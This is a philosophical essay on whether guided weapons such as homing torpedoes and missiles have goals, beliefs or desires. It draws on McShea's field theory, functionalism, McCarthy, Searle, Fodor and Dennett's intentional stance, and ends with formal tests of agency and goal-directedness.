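The biologist Daniel McShea accepts that the marble has a goal, though a minimal one. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argued that thermostats, torpedoes, food-seeking organisms and human goal-seeking share one organisation, in which a thing moves within a larger structure that directs it. He now calls that structure a field. A sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched, and the field can guide it back if a current carries it away. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) identifies a homing torpedo's field as the sound spreading out from the target ship. The torpedo can find its course from many places because the sound reaches all of them.

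McShea treats persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness. He makes an empirical claim, not a definition, when he says that all the goal-directed systems we know of depend on fields. He agrees with the cyberneticists about how a torpedo works, but thinks concentrating on its sensor, controller and rudder makes it easy to overlook the sound, without which the circuits would have no information about where the ship is.

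But the sound would not guide anything without the torpedo's circuits. A crate drifting beside the torpedo is in the same sound field and does not turn. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept the general point, noting that dung beetles steer by the Milky Way while most things in the Milky Way do not. The field explains how a torpedo can find the ship from so many directions, but we still have to look inside the torpedo to learn why it has a goal and the crate doesn't.

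The claim that fields are always needed is also doubtful for weapons. McShea says that a self-driving car could in principle follow stored instructions without an external field, but that the slightest error would ruin its journey. Yet some missiles use inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's position from measurements of its acceleration. Such a missile can correct for a gust of wind without receiving a signal from its target. McShea might reply that inertia or gravity supplies the field, but neither indicates where the target is.

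Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, note that on this theory a heat-seeking missile is goal-directed in the same way as a bacterium following a trail of sugar. McShea accepts such comparisons. He says that having a goal may involve less than people suppose, and that because goal-directedness comes in degrees, one can still rank the marble far below a developing embryo.

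The best recent objection to such a scale is that it leaves out a difference in kind. Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run down towards equilibrium, from "targeted" ones, which stay away from equilibrium by exploiting that tendency. The marble loses its energy and stops. An organism uses the energy it takes in to keep itself from decaying, and it generates its own sources of guidance. Field theory counts both the marble and the organism as goal-directed and leaves out this difference.

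A torpedo doesn't fit neatly into either class. It uses battery power to hold a course that it would otherwise lose, so it does more than run down. But it doesn't use that energy to preserve itself, and it made neither the ship's noise nor the circuits that respond to it. A heated house doesn't fit neatly either, since the furnace keeps the house warmer than the street but doesn't repair itself. The objection therefore separates weapons from organisms more clearly than it separates weapons from marbles. McShea could accept the distinction and say that it concerns autonomy, which he regards as an elaboration of goal-directedness. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, would not separate the two in this way, because they base both goals and the standards that make error possible on self-maintenance. If they are right, Jonas was also right that a machine that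 misses its target fails to achieve our goal rather than its own.

### What an inquiry could say about the missile

If the inquiry into the missile that sank the ferry agreed to use "goal" only to mean a state that a system reaches plastically and persistently, the missile's engineers could write that its goal was to close on the strongest radar echo. Trials could show this claim to be false, so it would be more than a figure of speech. It implies, for instance, that a stronger echo nearby might have drawn the missile away from the ferry. The engineers could also compare two missiles and report that one kept to its goal through heavier disturbances.

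The engineers could not infer from the missile's having a goal in this sense that it wanted the ferry sunk, knew the ferry was there, or decided that the passengers' deaths were acceptable. A marble in a bowl also has a goal in this sense, and nobody thinks that it wants to reach the bottom or could be at fault for going there. The engineers could exclude the marble by adopting Wright's or Bedau's narrower sense. But they would then have to ask why this guidance system went into service when others did not, or who expected to gain from its hits, and they could not answer without talking about the people who chose it.

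## Does functionalism give a guided weapon beliefs and desires?

Bedau and his predecessors tried to define goals without mentioning minds. Functionalists define mental states themselves, each by its causal role. If they are right, and a circuit in the missile plays the role of a desire to hit the ship, then the missile has that desire even though it has no brain, and the mental reading of "the missile seeks the ship" is true.

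### From behaviour to inner causes

Functionalism developed in the 1960s, partly in response to the failings of behaviourism. Gilbert Ryle, usually counted among the behaviourists, had treated a belief, such as a gardener's expectation of rain, as a complex disposition to behave in certain ways. Peter Geach objected in 1957 that this takes the gardener's wishes for granted (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Materialism, Then and Now*). A corrupt gardener who wanted to ruin the garden would act differently on the same expectation. Samuel Johnson may have begun his penance in Uttoxeter market-place by standing bareheaded until the rain came. Nobody would recognise this as the behaviour of a man expecting rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

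Functionalists accept that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other states, and they include this in their definition of belief. They also regard mental states as inner causes of behaviour, so a record of a torpedo's inputs and outputs might not show whether it had desires.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), stayed closest to behaviourism. He defined a mental state primarily as a "state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and left it to science to discover which states these are, though he expected them to be brain states. Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, quotes his definition of a purpose as an "information-sensitive mental cause". A man's desire for a drink causes him to get one, and it normally goes away if he learns that he already has one. Armstrong also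 held that in purposive activity, information about the current state of affairs has to get back to whatever is driving the activity. A homing torpedo has this kind of feedback, and its movements have an information-sensitive cause, so only the word "mental" could rule out its having a purpose. Armstrong could not rule this out merely because the torpedo has no brain, since he had defined mental states by what they do.

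In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) compared minds to abstract machines. A machine table gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of state and sensory inputs. Putnam proposed that being in pain is a state of this kind, which very different materials could realise. His main argument was that an octopus can be hungry just as a mammal can, although their chemical states when hungry probably differ. If so, hunger cannot be one particular chemical state. Putnam also allowed that a body with an immaterial soul might realise the right table.

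In 1972 David Lewis described a way of obtaining the definitions from common-sense psychology. We collect the commonplaces about mental states, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. We join these into one long sentence and replace each mental word with a variable. The result is a claim that there are states related in certain ways to one another, to inputs and to outputs. A desire is whatever state fits the variable that replaced "desire". Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this method removes the mental words but keeps the words for inputs and outputs. Lewis required only that most of the commonplaces be true.

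### A torpedo's state table

Block's *What is functionalism* illustrates this kind of definition with a machine that has only two states. If the machine is in its first state and receives a 1, it emits "Odd" and goes into its second state, where another 1 makes it emit "Even" and go back. Being in the first state is nothing more than being such that 1s would have these effects, in this order.

A simple torpedo can also have just two states. Suppose there are three possible inputs, namely silence, a noise, and contact with something solid:

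| State | Silence | Noise | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | circles; stays in A | steers towards the noise; goes to B | keeps circling; stays in A |
| B | holds its course; goes to A | steers towards the noise; stays in B | explodes |

An engineer would call A "searching" and B "homing". The fuse works only in B, so the torpedo doesn't explode if it bumps into a rock while circling. Lewis's method lets us define B without either name. A torpedo is in B if it has two states, *P* and *Q*, that fit everything in the table, and it is now in *Q*. For example, a noise must take it from *P* to *Q*, and contact must set off the explosive in *Q* but not in *P*.

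B is more like a belief that something is making a noise nearby than a desire to hit the ship, and A is more like a belief that nothing is making a noise nearby. A torpedo in B does head for the ship and explode on reaching it, but it leaves B as soon as the noise stops, whereas losing sight of a ship does not make a sailor stop wanting to hit it. A desire to hit the ship should explain the circling as well as the homing, so the torpedo would have to have it in both states. The table contains no third state that accompanies A and B.

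A functionalist could reply that the wiring behind the whole table is the desire, since people also have standing desires, such as the desire to stay alive, that they never switch off. But this desire would not respond to information as the man's desire for a drink does in Armstrong's example. Suppose another torpedo has already crippled the ship, but her pumps are still running. The first torpedo will carry on towards the noise, because none of its three inputs could indicate that the ship has been crippled.

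### What a desire has to do

Godfrey-Smith argues that Armstrong's formula fails for beliefs, because no belief goes with any particular behaviour. Two people who believe Baltimore is in Maryland may act differently. Even in a quiz with a million dollars at stake, one of them might give the wrong answer because she thinks the money would corrupt her. The same is true of most desires. Someone who wants to get to work on time might do almost anything, depending on what he believes about the trains.

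Godfrey-Smith makes an exception for a few desires that aim only at an act, such as the desire to shut one's eyes. If the torpedo has a desire at all, it seems to be of this kind. It turns towards the noise whatever the circumstances, so we could say it "wants" to do that. A desire for the ship to be hit would sometimes have to produce other movements, such as a detour round a breakwater.

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how beliefs and desires combine. He suggested, as an approximation, that people act as if they multiplied the value of each possible outcome by their degree of belief that it will happen. Suppose a gunner picks up an echo that could be a warship or a ferry. He values sinking the warship at 10, sinking the ferry at −100 and holding fire at 0. If *p* is his degree of belief that it is a warship, the expected value of firing is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*).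 At *p* = 0.7 this is 7 − 30 = −23, so he holds fire. At *p* = 0.95 it is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so he fires. Firing becomes the better choice when *p* rises above 10/11, or about 0.91. A more callous gunner, who values sinking the ferry at only −10, would fire at *p* = 0.7, since the expected value would be 7 − 3 = 4.

The gunners have the same belief at *p* = 0.7 but act differently because they want different things. We can distinguish their beliefs from their desires by changing one without changing the other. If we showed the first gunner a timetable proving that no ferry was due, he might fire, even though he cared about ferries as much as before. But nothing in the torpedo's table corresponds to *p* or to the value of a ferry. We could explain its steering equally well by saying that it is certain it hears a warship or that it has doubts but doesn't mind sinking a ferry.

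The torpedo in the table also differs from the baby in Armstrong's example of coloured blocks, who can perceive something without responding to it. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Armstrong says that a baby who can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can treat them differently "if it should want to". He compares perceiving something to getting a door key that one may never use. The torpedo cannot detect a noise and ignore it, so B has the roles of both detecting the noise and responding to it.

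Desires also compete, and experience can change them. A captain who wants to sink a ship may want to save his own crew more, and he may no longer want to sink it when he learns what it is carrying. Putnam required something similar of any creature that can feel pain: it must have something like a "preference function", which ranks outcomes, and something like an "inductive logic", which enables it to learn from experience. The torpedo has neither. Without such conditions, Putnam's theory would not exclude even a stone, because he concedes that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description.

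### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs to much simpler things. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He proposed ascribing mental qualities one at a time, since a machine might have some and lack others.

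McCarthy gave several criteria for a good set of beliefs to ascribe to a machine. The set should include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, change reasonably with new observations, and be as consistent as possible. If we also ascribe goals, the machine should generally do what it believes will achieve them. If it makes assertions, it should normally believe them. McCarthy also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes, so an unchanging stone gets none.

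McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that switches the heat off a degree above the set temperature and on a degree below it. He ascribed to it three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). It has no beliefs, on his account, about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on. He granted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat and that their intellectual benefit is "modest". He made them partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to attribute beliefs to machines, but he also saw an advantage in describing all thermostats alike, however they measure temperature.

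McCarthy had used this way of talking at home. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. Neither was mistaken. The controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The inquiry into the sunk ferry could likewise ask whether the missile had "believed" that the ferry gave the strongest echo, or had tried to turn away but its fins had jammed. The distinction is useful, but the engineers could also draw it by asking whether the fault was in the sensor or the fins.

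McCarthy's criterion of legitimacy is harder to meet than his examples suggest. A woman who believes the room is too cold may fetch a jumper, close a window, or put up with the cold to save money, depending on what else she believes and wants. We can expect only a signal to the furnace from a thermostat that "believes" the same thing. The same words therefore express much less information about the thermostat than about the woman. McCarthy could reply that the information is the same in kind, but then his theory leaves open how much of a belief's usual role a machine can lack and still have the belief.

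It is also unclear whether the torpedo in B would believe that there is a ship nearby or just that there is a noise. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where people hardly ever find two different solutions unless the message is very short. He expected that systems of practical interest would seldom have radically different but equally good ascriptions. But a torpedo with two states and three inputs is like a very short cryptogram. McCarthy also said that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to state its belief belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. We could say the same about the torpedo and the word "ship".

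### Searle's objection

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle replied to McCarthy that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. He concluded that a theory implying that thermostats have beliefs is false, because it loses the distinction it was meant to explain. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's later recollection that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy replied that it had three.

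Searle's objection depends on our being more certain that thermostats lack beliefs than we are of any theory of belief. That is reasonable for thermostats, but theories sometimes correct our classifications, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. McCarthy still distinguishes people from thermostats, which he says do not reason or have beliefs about their own beliefs, but he gives up the idea that people have beliefs and thermostats have none. A functionalist who wants to preserve that difference can require a belief to combine with various desires, as the woman's does. The thermostat and the torpedo then have no beliefs, because they lack states that combine in this way and not because they are machines.

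Searle would not have accepted this as a complete answer. In the same paper, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for responding to Chinese characters so well that people outside his room think he speaks Chinese. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If Searle was right, a richer state table would not give a missile beliefs either. Defenders of functionalism have often replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, not to the man alone. They would similarly have to ascribe a missile's beliefs to the whole missile, not to any one circuit.

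### Too much and too little

In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), Block presented functionalists with a dilemma. If they describe the roles of mental states loosely, their theories are too liberal and attribute minds to things that have none, but if they describe the roles more strictly, their theories are too chauvinistic and deny minds to creatures that may have them.

Block illustrated the first problem by imagining that the people of China were each given a radio and told to do the work of a single nerve cell, so that together they controlled an artificial body for an hour. If functionalism is true, and they reproduce the organisation of someone's brain, the whole system should have that person's mental states, including pains. Block thought this at least very doubtful. A functionalist could try to exclude such cases with a condition like the one Putnam used to rule out swarms of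 bees, that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that are separately capable of it. This condition would also rule out the Pelican as a whole, because each of the pigeons on board could feel pain. A similar condition for beliefs would be awkward, though, because a person who swallowed a tiny thinking creature would presumably not stop thinking.

The descriptions of inputs and outputs cause similar trouble. If the definition of desire mentions movements of arms and legs, it excludes missiles, which have fins, but it also excludes dolphins. If we instead describe inputs and outputs only by numbers, the torpedo's table specifies only a pattern, which an electrician could reproduce exactly with four lamps and three buttons. Nobody would think that the lamps wanted to hit a ship, or even that they were homing on anything. Block's example was the economy of Bolivia, which a rich financier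 might manipulate until its credits and debits matched a person's inputs and outputs.

A functionalist could look for a description in between, with inputs such as "a sound from the left" and outputs such as "a turn to the left". This would exclude the lamps without excluding dolphins, but missiles would also meet the input and output conditions. A functionalist could instead take the roles from scientific psychology rather than common sense. Human memory and attention have many peculiarities, and no existing weapon shares them all. But intelligent Martians might not share them either, and it would be chauvinistic to deny Martians beliefs for that reason, so it is hard to see why the same reason should count against missiles.

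### Paramecia and heat sensors

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires involve mental representations. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he tried to explain why very simple creatures have none, using the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that responds to light. Light intensity is a lawful property, meaning that it figures in laws of nature. A law can therefore connect the light directly to the organism's movement, and we don't need a representation to explain the connection.

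People also respond to properties that figure in no such laws. Fodor's example is the property of being a crumpled shirt. No law of nature is about crumpled shirts as such, and no simple sensor could detect them all, because they differ in colour, size, material and folds. To recognise one, a person has to infer what it is from the properties her eyes can detect and what she knows about shirts. Fodor thought that we need mental representations to explain this, because she can respond to the shirt as a shirt only by representing it as one.

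A heat sensor is like the paramecium. Physical laws connect the temperature of an aircraft's engine to the infrared radiation it emits, and that radiation to a voltage in the sensor. These laws do not involve the property of being an aircraft, let alone an enemy aircraft. By Fodor's test, a missile that simply steers towards the strongest heat source has no representation of an aircraft, so it cannot have a belief about one or a desire to hit one.

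A missile that used a camera and stored images to recognise frigates would be a harder case. Frigates differ in length and outline, and each looks different from the bow, from the side and in fog, so no single lawful property is common to them all. If the missile responded to frigates as a group, Fodor's test would favour ascribing representations to it. Its engineers might object that it responds only to physical patterns of light, but so do the woman's eyes. Under a test like Bennett's for goals, the engineers would have to show that one simple physical rule covers all the patterns the missile accepts. If the missile took a painted raft for a frigate, deciding whether it was wrong would require a further theory of what makes a representation false.

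Even if this missile represented frigates, it might not want to hit them. Suppose its program steers it towards anything it classifies as a frigate and does nothing else with the classification. The missile would then have something more like a belief than the torpedo's B, but its "desire" would still be a fixed connection between one kind of input and one kind of movement.

### Which weapons would functionalists exclude?

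A functionalist who defines beliefs and desires by their roles in common-sense psychology should say that weapons with one fixed response to one kind of signal, such as missiles that simply steer towards heat or torpedoes that steer towards noise, have neither. Nothing in these weapons plays most of the role of a desire. Their goals do not combine with varying beliefs or compete with other goals, and no information could lead the weapons to revise them. A warship's gunner, even when obeying orders, has desires that combine with his changing beliefs, compete with each other and can be revised in light of new information.

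Making the weapon more accurate would not help it qualify as having beliefs and desires, because a torpedo that hit every ship it heard, in any current, could still have the same state table. A less accurate weapon might have a better claim if it stored its information and goals separately. McCarthy describes programs that store sentences about the world, draw inferences from them, and do whatever they conclude will advance their goals. Suppose such a program controlled an underwater vehicle and stored the information that a submarine was probably behind an island, that the battery would last forty minutes, and that a second submarine was nearer but less important. The vehicle might go round the island, give up the hunt to save its battery, or switch to the second submarine, and new information about any of these could change its course.

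The vehicle's goals would then do much of what desires do in people. A functionalist could still require more, such as the ability to learn which targets were worth pursuing, but could not deny that the vehicle has beliefs and desires merely because engineers had built it. Role-based definitions like those Putnam and Lewis proposed do not mention how a thing came to have its states. If a storm in a scrapyard assembled a vehicle with the same circuits and stored sentences, that vehicle would have whatever beliefs and desires the navy's vehicle has, even though nobody had wanted it to find a submarine.

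## Is the intentional description true, useful or a figure of speech?

A functionalist has to know what goes on inside an underwater vehicle to find out whether it has beliefs. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett started instead from outside the machine, with a person playing chess against a computer. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that the person could use to predict the computer's moves.

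### Three stances towards one torpedo

A person who takes the physical stance uses the object's physical state and the laws of nature to predict what it will do. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and predicts what the object will do if each part does its job. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the object as rational, decides what goals and information it has, and expects it to do whatever would best serve those goals.

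The design and intentional stances make prediction easier, but they rely on assumptions that may be false. Predictions from the design stance fail when a part breaks, and Dennett thought we can normally foresee breakdowns only from the physical stance. Predictions from the intentional stance also fail when the design is poor. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent did best to work out the program's most rational move. The same person could take the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

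We can try these stances on a simple torpedo that turns towards the side where the noise is louder and starts to circle soon after the noise stops. The captain of the ship it is chasing wants to know what it will do in four situations.

| Situation | Prediction from the design stance | Prediction from the intentional stance | What the torpedo does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship moves to the torpedo's left | turns left | turns left | turns left |
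| The ship stops its engines | soon circles | carries on to where the noise stopped | soon circles |
| A breakwater lies between them | runs into the wall | goes round the wall | runs into the wall |
| The ship moves left, but seawater has silenced the left-hand receiver | turns left | turns left | turns right |

The physical stance would give the captain the right prediction every time, but the calculation would take far longer than the torpedo takes to arrive. The intentional stance never gives a correct prediction that the design stance misses. In the second and third situations it gives a wrong one, because it treats the torpedo as a rational hunter, which would remember where the ship was or look for a way round the wall.

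We could improve these predictions by saying that the torpedo wants only to turn towards noise, and has no memory and no beliefs about walls. The intentional stance then gives the same predictions as the design stance, but only because we used the design to choose the beliefs and desires. Anyone who knows how this torpedo works gains no new correct predictions from the intentional stance.

The intentional description may still help a captain who doesn't know whether the torpedo detects sound, magnetism or his ship's wake, because he can expect it to follow him when he turns. He might also try to guess the design from what the engineers would have wanted, but then he is taking the intentional stance towards the engineers, not the torpedo.

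*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies Bennett's test for goals to the intentional stance. Under this test, ascribing a desire adds something only if it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. The simple torpedo fails, but a vehicle that stores information about islands, batteries and rival targets might pass. An enemy who knew that the vehicle's battery was nearly flat could predict that it would stop pursuing its target, without understanding any of its program.

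### From a thermostat to a person

In 1971 Dennett said that an opponent would predict the same moves whether the chess computer was described as having beliefs or information, and that the choice of stance was a practical matter. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object therefore counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational, whether or not it really has beliefs.

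Ten years later, Dennett went further in *True Believers* (1981), where he claimed that a believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and "voluminously". If he is right, showing that the intentional description is useful enough also shows that it is true.

One objection to the intentional strategy is that it works for everything. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The strategy correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answered that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

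Dennett credits Robert Nozick with another objection, that whether something has beliefs would depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer does not need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, and Martians with superhuman knowledge of physics might not need to ascribe any to us. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. Dennett replied that the Martians would still miss something objective unless they saw that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance would succeed does not depend on whether we choose to adopt it.

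He illustrated its power with a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who relies on physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian would need to calculate the path of every other vehicle on the way, and he would be baffled that the human had managed with so little information.

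Dennett then argued that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. McCarthy had credited a thermostat with three beliefs about the temperature of a room, but Dennett pointed out that the same device, with different attachments, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its "belief" is about a room only because we connected it to one. Suppose we give it an eye that can see people shivering, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to learn to choose its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. With each addition, it suits fewer other jobs, and its states become more specifically about heating a room. Dennett found "no magic moment" at which such a device starts to represent the world, only differences of degree that eventually become enormous.

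We can do the same with the torpedo. Its steering loop could also point a camera at whoever is speaking. If we add charts, a memory and several ways of recognising a ship, it becomes harder to imagine any other use for the whole system. But two things can differ in an important way even if small steps lead from one to the other. Ice heated a few degrees at a time still changes sharply twice, when it melts and when it boils. Dennett's argument succeeds only if having beliefs consists in having the connections and abilities he adds, and an opponent can deny this at every step.

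### Real patterns

"Useful" and "true" still seem different, because a false description can be useful. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to connect the two by comparing beliefs to patterns in data. He printed frames of 900 dots, arranged in ten black, then ten white, and so on, and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. With little noise, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. With enough noise, the exceptions take so many bits to list that the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

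He used the Game of Life to show that such a pattern can matter even to someone who knows all the physics. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. In principle, about ten trillion cells could be arranged into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict every move with certainty by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. She could also usually predict White's move in seconds by working out which move is best.

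Suppose we record the torpedo's heading every second for ten minutes and know where the ship was. Saying "It was trying to reach the ship" and listing the exceptions would probably be shorter than listing all 600 headings. By Dennett's standard, that description captures a real pattern. "It turned towards the louder side" would be shorter still, because it needs fewer exceptions, but Dennett allows two patterns in the same data to be equally real. In one of his examples, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. Each interpreter is right in some cases where the other is wrong, and Dennett thinks that even her suicide might not show that Brown had described her real beliefs and Jones had not.

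Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objected that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how the intentional level relates to more physical ones. The simplest cases support this. "It wants to get to the ground as directly as possible" describes a falling stone more briefly than a list of its positions does. To exclude the stone, we have to compare this description with the law of gravity as well as with the list. Dennett in effect made this kind of comparison when he asked what the strategy added in the case of the lectern. The same comparison casts doubt on the torpedo's "attempt" to reach the ship, because the rule about the rudder is simple and makes better predictions.

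### Thirsty lawns and falling stones

Searle thought that Dennett had blurred a plain distinction. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three sentences about thirst. In the first, a man says that he is thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day. In the second, the man says that his lawn is thirsty because it has had no water for a week. In the third, he says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

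The first sentence is literally true because the man has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. This is intrinsic, or original, intentionality. The second is a figure of speech. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, because it is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. The third is literally true because the French words do have that meaning, but their intentionality is derived, because they have the meaning only through people using them to express their thoughts.

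Different statements about the torpedo would fall under different headings. If engineers use a voltage to stand for the ship's bearing, the voltage has derived intentionality. It really represents the bearing, just as a dot on a sonar screen represents a ship. "The torpedo wants to hit the ship" is a metaphor, like the remark about the lawn. Searle does not object to such metaphors, and expects people eventually to forget they are metaphors and the words to acquire new literal meanings. This may already have happened to "seek". If so, an engineer who says that the torpedo seeks ships is speaking literally, but is not attributing a mind to it.

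Searle argued that anyone who rejects the distinction must conclude that everything has a mind. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the formula *S* = ½*gt*². He also quoted a pharmacology journal article that calls the gut "highly intelligent" and credits it with decision-making. He asked whether anyone really believes there is no difference in principle between this "gut brain" and the brain.

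In his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), Dennett complained that he had composed and rebutted a version of this argument a dozen years earlier, in the passage about the lectern. His answer works for the stone, because we can already calculate where it will be at any moment from the formula, and attributing a desire to it adds nothing. Dennett can therefore deny a sharp boundary without finding minds everywhere, just as a geographer can deny a sharp boundary between hills and mountains without finding mountains everywhere.

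But this answer does not remove Searle's basic disagreement with Dennett. Searle thinks that when the man is thirsty, there is a fact about how he feels, whether or not ascribing thirst to him would help anyone predict his behaviour. Dennett can reply that how well the ascription would predict his behaviour is also an objective fact. Searle could accept this and still deny that being thirsty consists in being predictable in this way.

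Dennett's argument is stronger for unfamiliar cases. He imagines physiologists who describe one state of a spider's nervous system as representing where the fly is, and others as representing the best and second-best routes to it. On Searle's view, these states have real intentionality only if the spider is conscious, and Searle thinks that a thing is either conscious or not. Yet Dennett notes that Searle also said he had no idea whether fleas or crabs are conscious. Searle replies that marginal cases do not abolish a distinction, and a fact may indeed exist even if we cannot discover it. But he has not told the physiologists how to find out whether their description is literal or figurative, and an engineer with a sufficiently unusual machine would have the same problem.

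### Does evolution make human intentionality derived?

Dennett also attacked the idea that people have original intentionality. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", he suggested that people are survival machines for their genes. Engineers put receivers in a torpedo because receivers help it find ships, and people have inner ears because ancestors with a good sense of balance left more descendants. If design makes the torpedo's intentionality derived, he argued, then ours is derived too, because natural selection designed us. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett said he was dumbfounded that philosophers had dismissed or ignored this suggestion, since the biology was not controversial.

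A philosopher can accept all of the biology and still reject the conclusion that our intentionality derives from that of our genes. Searle defines derived intentionality as the result of somebody else's uses of a thing or attitudes towards it. Torpedoes fit this definition because engineers have attitudes towards them. Our intentionality can't derive from genes in this way, because genes have no attitudes towards people and natural selection is not an agent. Dennett admitted that the intentionality of genes looks like a paradigm of the as-if kind. If genes have only as-if intentionality, they can't be the source of ours.

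Searle's view of biological functions supports this answer. In a passage that Dennett quotes in his review, Searle says that the heart has no functions beyond its causal relations, and that we call some of its effects functions because they matter to us. If so, natural selection assigns no purposes that our thoughts could inherit. Dennett thought this showed how much Searle had to give up. On Searle's view, an aeroplane's wings would really be for flying, but an eagle's would not. A biologist who called the eagle's wings adaptations for flight would be no closer to the truth than one who called them racks for displaying feathers.

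Searle has the stronger argument about derivation. Evolution explains why people get thirsty, but a man's thirst still belongs to him and not to his genes, because explaining how a state arose does not show that its meaning is derived from something else. But Dennett's argument weakens a common reason for denying that machines have original intentionality. If natural selection can produce creatures with thoughts of their own, then being designed does not by itself show that a machine has none. Searle therefore needs another reason to deny original intentionality to the torpedo, and he thinks that we can fully understand intentionality only through its relation to consciousness. The dispute is then about whether the torpedo is conscious rather than about who designed it.

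### Turning the stance into a test

Dennett said that a good intentional description predicts more than its rivals can in practice, but he gave no procedure for comparing them. Orseau, McGill and Legg supplied one in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a "device" by the output it gives for each input, and an "agent" by the quantity it acts to maximise. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to calculate from a system's behaviour alone how probable it is that the system is one or the other. They illustrate the method with the path of an object moving around a simple grid.

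A made-up example with a torpedo shows how such a calculation works. On the "reflex" hypothesis, the torpedo has a fixed rule that connects the louder side to the rudder. On the "goal" hypothesis, it makes whichever turns it finds bring it closer to the noise. Engineers who cannot look inside the torpedo start by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. They then reverse the steering, so that every command to turn left turns the torpedo right.

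A simple reflex should make things steadily worse. The toy loop with *k* = 0.5, which used to halve its error at each step, would now increase it by half, from 10 degrees to 15 and then to 22.5. The engineers therefore give persistent wrong turns a probability of 0.95 under "reflex". Under "goal" they give them 0.2, because even a torpedo that could learn might not discover the change in time. They launch it, and it keeps turning the wrong way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "reflex" is now

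(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 0.83.

If the torpedo had recovered instead, the probability of "goal" would have risen to 0.4 / 0.425, or about 0.94. The result also depends on the engineers' initial probabilities. If they had given "goal" a probability of 0.9 before the trial, the same wrong turns would have raised the probability of "reflex" only from 0.1 to about 0.35.

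Reversing the steering is also a natural way to apply another definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. The simple torpedo is not an agent by this definition, because it keeps giving the same commands, like Perry's thermostat when the heat escapes up the chimney. But the result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If we include the navy's engineers, the whole system may well be an agent, because the engineers would notice the misses and rewire the next torpedo.

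In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly a system is directed at a goal. They start with a supposed goal, expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each attainable level of success, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives them models of systems that pursue the goal well or badly, without further assumptions about how those systems behave. The score depends on how accurately the best of these models predicts what the system does.

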